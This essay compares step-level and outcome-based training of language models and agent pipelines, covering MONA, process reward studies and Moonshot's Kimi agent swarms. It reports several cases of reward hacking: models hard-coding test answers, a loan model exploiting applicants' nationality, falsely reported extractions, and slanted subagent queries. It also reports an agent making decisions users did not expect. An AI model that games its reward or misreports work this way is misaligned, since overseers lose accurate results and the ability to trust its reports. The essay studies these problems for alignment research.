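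They also tried a third task for language models, an auction with several agents, but left it out of the main paper because its results were inconclusive. The successful tasks are therefore ones in which the researchers managed to make ordinary training go wrong. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong elsewhere.

The model could not reason privately before writing in either task, so its hacks had to come from trial and error during training, which reinforced whatever worked. A modern reasoning model could work out a hack in its chain of thought and carry out the first part because it expects the second part to earn reward. MONA does not reward this, but these experiments did not test whether a model capable of such planning would refrain.

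MONA does not protect against a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming task, some of the models cheated in the second step by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, since listing every case takes more characters. This ordinary patch worked because they knew what the hack looked like.

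To address single-step hacks, they propose making each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. Pipelines have an advantage here, because the designer has already divided the work. The final step can still be hacked, however. In the iron review, MONA would stop the screening call from dropping awkward trials to please the readers of the summary. But the call that writes the summary would still earn its reward directly from those readers, and it could please them by leaving out the same trials. A reader who compared the summary with the screening answers could at least notice the omission.

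## What step-level training costs or gains in performance

The alignment tax is the performance or money that developers give up by choosing a safer training method. The loan experiment shows why this tax is hard to measure, since ordinary training earned more reward than MONA only by using the applicants' nationality. The comparison is cleaner in mathematics because anyone can check the final answer. Researchers have compared step-level and result-level feedback in mathematics since 2022.

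### School mathematics in 2022

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one faulty step in the model's reasoning.

The process-based starting model was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. The outcome-based alternative started with a model given only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

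| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
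| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on right answers alone gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitation (23.5% versus 22.3%) but a much higher trace error. One example problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

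Step-level feedback therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but it took more labour, because a written solution runs to hundreds of tokens and a right answer is only one to four. Besides making the steps readable, it reduced error more when the models could decline the 30% of problems on which they were least confident. Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error then fell about fivefold for the model trained to imitate written solutions, but only threefold for the model trained on right answers.

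The last two rows come closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of reward, and their results are tied. The process version treated each step as a separate episode. It sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one its reward model scored highest, and moved on, so later results did not affect earlier steps. But because people had annotated only 1,560 solutions, the process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, so final answers had already influenced its scores.

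The outcome reward model also learned more about steps than its labels contained. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77%, probably because checking a step is easier than working out the answer. Small differences in trace error mean little, because the rate depends on how many raters must find a fault. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find one and 31.7% if either was enough.

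### OpenAI's negative alignment tax

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from a competition-level collection called MATH. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a process reward model learned to predict the labels. An outcome reward model learned to predict only whether a solution reached the right answer. Each reward model then picked one solution from as many as 1,860 for every test problem.

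The process model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 problems. It beat the outcome model however many solutions they chose from, and its lead grew as that number rose. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

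The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller test to remove that difference. They used the large process model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. The models trained on step labels performed better at every amount of data, even when the large model had corrected the outcome labels to reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Choosing convincing but wrong solutions to label made step labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

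OpenAI reported that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning the safer method also performs better. It added that nobody knew how far the result would extend to other fields.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a better judge for choosing among finished answers. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on either reward, so the experiment does not show that a model trained by such a judge answers better or reasons more honestly. DeepSeek's later experience fits this distinction, since it found process reward models useful for ranking responses but dropped them from training.

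Both studies also concern the reasoning steps of a single model, so neither measures what step-level training would cost a pipeline.

### How much data final results require

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, training on final results needs only modestly more data than training on each step, even though a score for each step carries more information than a single score at the end. They compare two sets of recorded runs, one with the true reward for every step and one with only the total reward for each run.

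Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then uses these estimates as if someone had supplied them. Suppose there are N recorded runs of H steps each, and K candidate reward functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how well a new policy would score is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / N)

C measures how well the recorded runs cover what the new policy does. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches the situation and takes the action to how often the old policy did. Solving for N shows that doubling the number of steps, H, multiplies the number of runs that suffice by eight if nothing else changes. That increase is substantial, but the number of runs grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

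The new proof only needs to compare the new and old policies at single steps. Earlier analyses of this kind of data compared them over whole runs, which gives much larger ratios, which are worse. Suppose a run has 20 steps, earlier choices do not affect later situations, and the new policy takes certain actions twice as often as the old one at every step. The ratio is 2 for a single step, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for a complete run of those actions.

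The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The final score is the sum of true rewards for the individual steps.
2. The true reward function is among the K candidates.
3. The recorded runs cover whatever the new policy will do, so that C is not too large.

The third assumption is hard for language models to meet. In a chain of thought, the situation at the last step includes everything written so far, so the ratio for that step is the ratio for the whole run. The usual guarantees for step rewards also depend on C, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but both guarantees become weak. A pipeline whose calls receive only short messages may do better, since many different histories can lead to the same message.

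The theorem defines success by the total reward, so it does not address whether individual steps stay meaningful. If every run has one search step and one screening step, adding 0.2 to every search reward and subtracting 0.2 from every screening reward leaves every total unchanged. Both versions predict the totals equally well, so the data cannot show which one describes the steps correctly.

The first assumption also excludes the cases that worry Ought. In the supplement pipeline, an extractor that falsely reported "none" raised the average final score. However that score is divided among the steps, the step rewards must add up to more, on average, in runs with the false report than in runs with the true one. A judge who compared the reports with the studies would rank the true report higher, so that judge's scores cannot be the step rewards in the theorem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude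 that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from imperfect algorithms. That may be right for performance alone.

### Rewarding sound steps as well as right answers

The strongest recent evidence that models can produce sound steps without losing accuracy comes from chess. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate 10,000 written analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covered three candidate moves, with what each captured or threatened, a likely continuation, and an estimated chance of winning. The fixed format let a simple program extract every claim and check it against the rules or Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person.

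They then trained each model in two ways from the same starting point. Outcome-only training rewarded a strong final move. Their method, verifiable process supervision, added a reward for correct claims. The weight on each kind of claim rose when the model was getting that kind wrong and fell as it improved. They repeated the comparison on GSM8K with a much smaller model, checking the arithmetic in each step.

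| Task and model | Training | Right answers | Quality of steps | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | Win-rate error 0.310 | 96.1% |
| | Then outcome only | 53.4% | Win-rate error 0.452 | 72.1% |
| | Then outcome and steps | 53.6% | Win-rate error 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | Win-rate error 0.346 | 97.8% |
| | Then outcome only | 54.1% | Win-rate error 0.732 | 31.2% |
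| | Then outcome and steps | 54.5% | Win-rate error 0.286 | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% of sums correct | 82.1% |
| | Then outcome only | 76.0% | 65.8% of sums correct | 62.1% |
| | Then outcome and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% of sums correct | 88.9% |

The win-rate error is the average gap between the model's estimate and the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency in chess means the model recommended the move it had given the highest chance of winning. After outcome-only training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model also began to repeat itself, and the average number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

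The last two rows for each model differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is best read as no loss rather than a gain. The improvement in the checked claims is also unsurprising, because training rewarded those same checks. Kim and colleagues therefore had three language models grade the reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At equal accuracy, their method averaged 3.42 and 3.27 out of 5 for the two chess models, compared with 2.58 and 2.27 for models trained on outcomes alone. Part of that lead may come from the format, since the outcome-only models in this comparison had not seen the example analyses.

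Accuracy hardly changed while the quality of the analysis varied widely. The models may therefore have chosen their moves largely without relying on the analysis they wrote. If so, better analysis is not a better record of how they decided. The method also keeps the final reward and applies the combined total to the entire response. It shows that developers can add step checks with few extra resources where a program can do the checking, but not what they would lose by training without the final reward.

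In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closer to that second question. They trained models to write and run short programs while solving mathematics problems. They split reference solutions into single steps, gave the model the correct history up to each step, and rewarded its next action for resembling the reference action. The reward for each step did not depend on the thinking that led to the action or on later results.

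Compared with imitation alone, this raised a Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 70.4% to 84.7% on the MATH500 test and from 38.5% to 48.8% on a set of olympiad problems. But the same model dropped from 68.1% to 64.0% on AMC23, and a Qwen3-4B model dropped from 35.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The other systems compared are other groups' methods, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the step-level reward. The method also needs a reference action for every step, which limits it to problems that someone can already solve.

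Cao and colleagues' Role Anchor penalty caused the largest loss that researchers measured in 2026, reducing the accuracy of their question-splitting pipeline by nearly half. That penalty is not a step-level score, and an ordinary pipeline would probably lose less, but the result shows that the loss can be large when a step helps the final answer by going outside its role. In Kim and colleagues' chess task, by contrast, sound analysis did not interfere with choosing a good move.

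The general case for outcome-only training in 2026 rests more on how easy the feedback is to obtain than on higher accuracy in a matched comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain and scale where a checker exists, and process rewards as harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) identifies getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models. Deriving the labels from final answers removes the need for annotators, but training on those labels amounts to outcome-based training again.

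### Tasks with no answer to check

All these experiments use tasks with an answer key, so the researchers could measure how much step-level training reduced performance. This loss is least known for tasks without an answer key, such as making a thirty-year forecast, where Ought's argument for judging steps is strongest.

Uesato and colleagues proposed using outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback for the rest. For example, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring the chips' area and power consumption, even if nobody knows which steps lead to a good layout. Judging the steps would require detailed expertise in chip design.

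They also warned against generalising from mathematics, where a faulty step usually spoils the answer, so training on answers also improves the steps. In other fields a bad step can raise the score. For example, an assistant trained for user satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In such fields outcome-based training would probably beat step-level training by a wider margin on outcome measures, but that margin would be weaker evidence of good work.

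Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an answer key, labelling the steps takes about as much work as labelling the result, because deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake. The same may be true of the iron summary, since someone who wanted to grade it honestly would have to check which trials the pipeline had dropped, and would come close to grading the screening decisions on the way. Step labels take more work than result labels if developers settle for quick ratings of the result by readers, but those ratings are easy to game.

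Byrnes's aeroplane example suggests a large loss in performance, because an auditor who has not followed the design cannot tell a useful email to the bolt supplier from thousands of useless ones. Rohin Shah gives a more hopeful example. An agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu. Because the overseer can see the history, they should next approve returning to the previous page, and then clicking the booking link. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

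The overseer can recover more easily from a wrong click, which is visible at once, than from a needless question about tempered steel, which may never look like an error. Researchers could measure how much performance step-level training loses on harder tasks by choosing questions whose outcomes they know but keep out of training, such as forecasts about events that have already happened. They would then have to make sure that the model had not memorized those events.

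### Whether to pay MONA's cost now

Commenters on Open Philanthropy's early 2025 post *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* discussed MONA's alignment tax. The main participants were Shah, who co-developed MONA and wanted more research on making it competitive, and Fabien Roger, an empirical AI safety researcher.

Roger doubted that such research would change what developers do. He argued that companies will adopt a technique anyway if it makes models more useful and is easy to find, and will ignore one that doesn't make models more useful, because the evidence that it reduces risk is weak. He thought step-level feedback was such an obvious way to prevent problems from long-term optimisation that any company with those problems would turn to it even without experiments on toy tasks.

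In replies collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah said that companies could use MONA in production almost immediately. The DeepMind team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, although approval was easier to define in their tasks than it would be in realistic ones. But Shah agreed that MONA reduces performance by an unknown amount, and saw no point in accepting that loss while ordinary methods kept models well enough behaved. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend using it now either.

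They disagreed about whether developers would recognise when to start. Shah imagined a coding model that learns to leave out error checks because this makes programs faster, and the people scoring its work don't notice. When the programs later fail, the company attributes this to the difficulty of anticipating everything and never suspects the training method. If it had also trained a model with MONA, it could have compared the two and found that the MONA model's code caused fewer bugs. The tax would then be negative, but the company would have to try MONA to find out.

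Roger found this plausible, and later added a note that the original objection had been at least somewhat wrong. Roger still expected that the models companies use to speed up safety research would probably not have invisible hacks of this kind. Roger thought companies would do more good by spending the same budget on using weaker models where possible, or on control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model is trying to cause harm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also doubted that MONA would perform well enough to justify spending part of the safety budget on it.

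Roger said this advice would change if the alignment tax were tiny, or if there were decent evidence of invisible long-term reward hacking with catastrophic consequences that MONA would prevent. The loan experiment does not provide such evidence, because its hidden hack had no catastrophic consequences.

Roger also suggested that companies disclose enough about their training for outsiders to notice when long-term optimisation might be causing a fault. Shah thought companies would have to be drastically more open to do this, which would conflict with security and commercial interests.

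Shah thought the best reason to work on MONA early was that a company's first attempt at it would go badly. The largest open question was how to provide approval that lets a model perform well, and Shah did not think anyone had yet tried to answer it. Heath published a small first attempt a year later, using a learned approver. The agent was trained only briefly and usually failed at its task.

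## Whether commercial practice has settled the question

Shah and Roger disagreed about when companies should use step-level training, but both assumed that companies were training on final results. That practice could settle the question by showing that outcome-based training is what developers use, that it performs better than the alternatives, or that it is safe enough. Companies' technical reports are good evidence of what they use, weaker evidence of what performs best, and hardly any evidence of what is safe.

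### What developers use

Developers who publish their methods mostly train reasoning models on final results. DeepSeek did so with R1, and Moonshot AI does so with its Kimi models. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a rule that scores the outcome wherever a task has a checkable solution.

Moonshot AI had already applied this to research. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a single agent that searches the web, reads pages and runs code, averaging 23 reasoning steps and more than 200 web addresses per task. One model does all the work that the iron review divides among separate calls, and it learns from whether the final answer is right. Training raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%, a record at the time. Moonshot cites OpenAI's Deep Research as an earlier product that showed how well the approach works.

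The agent's steps do receive different rewards. If a correct run has T steps and the final answer earns r, step i earns

r × γ^(T − i)

where γ is a number below 1. With r at 1 and γ at 0.95, the first action of a ten-step run earns 0.63 and the first action of a twenty-step run earns 0.38. This teaches the agent to finish quickly, but nobody has judged the action itself. A careless search at the start of a short, lucky run earns more than a careful one at the start of a long run.

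Moonshot objects to hand-built workflows mostly because they are hard to maintain. A developer who gives each agent a role through written instructions has to revise them whenever the underlying model or its environment changes. Demonstrations for a model to imitate are hard to collect for long tasks, and they go out of date when the tools change. The commenter on Ought's essay who hoped that modular systems would cost less had expected them to be easier to maintain, because developers could reuse the modules. Moonshot's objection would also apply to step-level training if each new tool needed a new judge.

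Companies still sell systems made of separate calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes two of them. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for software agents working in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code comes with subagents and lets users define more. Anthropic has also described sixteen copies of Claude building a compiler together. Neither company has disclosed whether it trains its models to coordinate or only instructs them to, so these products show that decomposition is commercially useful, but not how the companies trained the parts.

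Published research leans the same way as the companies. Zhang collected 84 works on teams of language models and related topics, and labelled 51 by type of reward. Only 2 are labelled "process", although another 15 are hybrids. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns against reading the counts as shares of the whole field.

### How Moonshot trains a team of agents

Within eight months of arguing for a single agent, Moonshot was again dividing work among several. Its K2.5 model can run as an "Agent Swarm", in which one copy of the model acts as an orchestrator. It splits a task into subtasks, creates a subagent for each, and combines their reports. Moonshot's reason was that an agent working through a large task one step at a time runs out of room for its reasoning and tool calls. Each subagent has its own working memory and sends back only what matters for the task.

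This resembles factored cognition, though a subtask can be a long piece of research and the orchestrator decides how to divide the task as it goes. Zhang calls it the clearest public example of a trained team.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on a fixed, earlier version of the model, and training treats their reports as it would treat a web page, as something the orchestrator observed. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach is trained. The orchestrator's reward is

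λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

| Part of the reward | What earns it | Why Moonshot included it |
|---|---|---|
| r_parallel | Creating subagents | Without it, the orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself |
| r_finish | Subagents completing their subtasks | Without it, the orchestrator may create crowds of subagents and give them no sensible division of work |
| r_perf | The success and quality of the final result | This is the actual goal |

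The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator learns only from the final result.

r_finish may look like a step-level score, but it measures completion. A subagent that misreads every trial and hands in its report has finished. The orchestrator could also earn r_finish by setting easy subtasks, much as the model in the MONA programming experiment wrote easy tests, although the shrinking weight limits how far this can go.

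Moonshot also limits the length of a run, counting the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents that need 10, 12 and 32 steps, the stage counts as 33 steps. With the same 54 steps divided evenly among the subagents, the stage would count as 19. The training tasks were too broad or too deep for one agent to finish within the limit, and Moonshot did not mention dividing the work in the instructions.

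*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the subagents: unstable training and the difficulty of telling which agents deserve credit for the result. Moonshot avoided the credit problem by not updating the subagents, whereas Li and colleagues tackled it by rerunning the task without one agent.

### Whether frozen subagents keep their roles

Freezing the subagents protects part of the system. Training on the final reward cannot make a subagent misreport what it read, because the subagent's weights never change. A private code is also harder to develop when only one side is learning, whereas both networks were learning in the translation experiment by Lee and colleagues. Moonshot started training with small subagents and later switched to larger ones, so instructions that relied on a quirk of the small ones would have stopped working.

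A similar academic system gives this some support. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters learned to assign subtasks to larger frozen models. Its reward combined the correctness of the final answer with scores for valid formatting, variety in its calls, and economy. The trained orchestrator also worked well, without more training, with larger models it had not been trained with. Its instructions must therefore have been meaningful to models that had no chance to learn a code.

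However, an instruction in plain English can still be slanted. If readers of the iron review reward confident summaries, the orchestrator could learn to ask a subagent for "trials showing that iron reduces fatigue" instead of "trials of iron and fatigue". Any competent subagent would understand the request and answer it honestly, but the record would omit the unfavourable trials. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in the frozen decision model of their loan task.

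The orchestrator also reads the subagents' reports, and freezing the subagents does not ensure that it uses them. It could learn to answer from memory, as the reader model did in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. Moonshot has released K2.5's weights, so outsiders could try Cao and colleagues' test on the swarm by altering one subagent's report and checking whether the answer changes.

Freezing the subagents also doesn't make them process-trained. Moonshot trained the fixed version itself and may already have used final results to do so. It froze the subagents to make training stable. Any benefit to readability is a side effect, which the company could give up once it finds a stable way to train all the agents together.

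Later versions are larger and less well documented. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the version that runs on the newer K3 model, still names the same training method and gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 in K2.5. According to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, Moonshot has not disclosed how it changed the training between K2.5 and K2.6. A person could read any one of 300 reports but is unlikely to read them all, so checking even a fully accurate record would require software.

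### What performs best

Kimi-Researcher's score rose from 8.6% to 26.9% after outcome-based training, which is strong evidence that such training improves a research agent. Moonshot did not compare it with workflows built from several leading models, because it wanted to test models rather than workflows. The result gives no evidence that an agent trained this way beats a good pipeline, or that training the pipeline's steps separately would have done worse.

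*Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* describes another search agent, ASearcher, which scored 58.1, 51.1 and 74.5 on three tests of search and reasoning using only basic tools. Its developers then added a summarising tool that ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and pooled the answers from 16 runs. The scores rose to 71.8, 75.0 and 83.4, ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher. ASearcher had not trained with the summariser, so a trained agent can benefit from a module with a separate function, although pooling may account for much of the gain.

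The K2.5 swarm's advantage over a single agent also depends on how the single agent manages its history. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single K2.5 agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when it ran out of room reached 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of information, it reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. All these figures compare a team with one agent, but choosing between outcome-based and process-based training would require comparing two teams with the same structure and different rewards.

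Training for orchestration does not seem to have given K2.5 a general advantage in coordinating other models. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, giving each model the same pool of subagents. K2.5 averaged 32.8, while three other open models scored about 40 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.5. K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved less time this way than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The setting differed from the one Moonshot had trained for, since orchestrators could not use tools themselves and saw only part of each task. Still, these scores are a reason not to assume that a team trained on final results has learned to divide work well in general.

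Gao and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the reports. Combining the reports was consistently the weakest skill. An accurate report from a subagent is of little use if the orchestrator loses or garbles it, and scoring only the subagent's work would not reveal the problem.

### The July 2025 dispute

Korbak and colleagues' July 2025 announcement of their paper on readable reasoning led to an argument in the comments about whether the field had abandoned an earlier safeguard. One commenter wrote that safety researchers had agreed a couple of years earlier to prioritize process-based training. The commenter quoted Anthropic's *Core views*, Uesato and colleagues, and Lightman and colleagues as evidence, and called the agreement "a line of some kind", though never a hard red line.

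The commenter thought the line had disappeared for three reasons. Outcome-based training seemed to perform better, it had not yet made reasoning opaque, and the reward hacking it caused was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought. The last two reasons are now weaker, because AISI found that monitorability was declining and Yan and Hewitt's monitor missed most cases of models following a faulty reward.

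The commenter concluded from this history that developers will be under strong pressure to cross a line if crossing it makes models more capable, or if it poses no serious and immediate danger. The commenter therefore doubted that a rule against training on the chain of thought would last once breaking it became useful enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have since accidentally graded reasoning, which is evidence of poor safeguards but not of the deliberate rule-breaking the commenter predicted.

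Shah replied that there had been no such line. Besides the people at OpenAI who preferred outcome-based training for safety reasons, Shah remembered perhaps five to ten at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Anthropic's published statement made it the best candidate for a company that had drawn a line, but Shah would have been surprised if the idea were central there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed with Shah's account. Some safety researchers had tried to hold the line, but most had not.

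The passages that the commenter quoted fit Shah's account better. They praise process-based training but don't commit anyone to giving up the alternative, and Uesato and colleagues recommended outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable measure of success. If companies had agreed to a safeguard and then dropped it, that would support the commenter's lesson that such agreements fail under commercial pressure. A preference that a minority held and companies never adopted is much weaker evidence for it.

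Shah also denied that the technical question was settled. Shah had never opposed outcome-based training on short tasks with checkable answers, and cared about the choice mainly for long tasks with no clear test of success. Companies showed signs of continuing to train on outcomes there too, but reasoning models had existed for only about a year and methods could change quickly. Kokotajlo was more pessimistic about competition and expected process-based training to produce less capable models. Kokotajlo thought both kinds of training were worth exploring separately, but that mixing them would be bad.

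A model trained to satisfy a judge at every step can learn steps the judge could not have produced, because people and models can often recognise a better step than they could have come up with themselves. This weakens one argument for Kokotajlo's view, which is that such a model can learn only what the judge knows. The argument does hold for imitation, and judging is still limited when the judge cannot see a step's value in advance, as with AlphaGo's move 37. Commercial results have not shown how much this limit reduces performance on long, fuzzy tasks, because companies have published no matched comparison there.

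### What could reverse the trend

One possible source of pressure is the difference between the questions Moonshot used to train Kimi-Researcher and the questions its users will ask. The company generated the training questions automatically, paired them with reliable answers wherever it could, and filtered out the ambiguous ones. It then offered the agent to users for research on any topic. Many of those users will ask questions like the one about iron, which have no answer key, and training on clear answers may not prepare an agent for those questions.

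For tasks whose results cannbe verified, Moonshot uses language models as judges. The judges for K2.5 score the work of chat assistants, coding agents and search agents against written rubrics, which cover helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, the appearance of finished documents and strict adherence to instructions. The company uses several rubrics to make any one of them harder to game. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, on an earlier model, describes how the company keeps updating the judge on verifiable work so that its scores for unverifiable work also improve.

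This is still outcome-based training if the judge reads a finished piece of work and gives it one score. But a company that runs such judges already has much of what step-level training needs. It could add a criterion that each screening verdict must match its trial, and reward the screening call on that criterion alone. The ratings that Gao and colleagues gave for dividing, assigning and combining work could also serve as rewards, although the paper used them only for evaluation. The present criteria are less promising for keeping the reasoning readable, since several reward how an answer looks, and Drori and colleagues found that training pressure on an output's appearance can also affect the reasoning behind it.

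Visible misbehaviour might also lead companies to change their training methods, if they think those methods caused it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns customers about "excessive proactiveness". When K3 meets a small problem or an unclear request mid-task, it may make decisions the user did not expect. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks. It does not blame outcome rewards, and it recommends writing stricter limits into the model's instructions. An overseer approving each action during training might have discouraged the behaviour, but so might a better mixture of tasks. As long as written instructions control the problem well enough, a company has little reason to replace its training method.

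K3 is also less suited to being one part of a pipeline, at least when a developer wants to divide a session that is already under way, because Moonshot trained it with its earlier thinking always available. Moonshot warns that K3's work may become highly unstable if software fails to pass all of that thinking back, or if K3 takes over a session that another model began.

If outside auditors asked to see how a system reached its results, a readable record of its separate steps would have commercial value. An audit that only tests behaviour, or checks that a company followed its own safety procedures, would not create demand for such a record, because a system trained entirely on outcomes could pass it.

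Developers may also find ways to improve a team without training it further. Gao and colleagues' method, SwarmExp, extracts written lessons from earlier runs, including useful skills, tricks and notes on what each model does well, and adds them to the orchestrator's instructions. This consistently improved performance on several of their tasks. Results may still influence which lessons SwarmExp extracts, so the method does not remove the pressure to favour whatever scores well. But a developer can read a lesson before the orchestrator uses it, unlike a change to the model's weights, and can delete one that recommends asking only for favourable trials.
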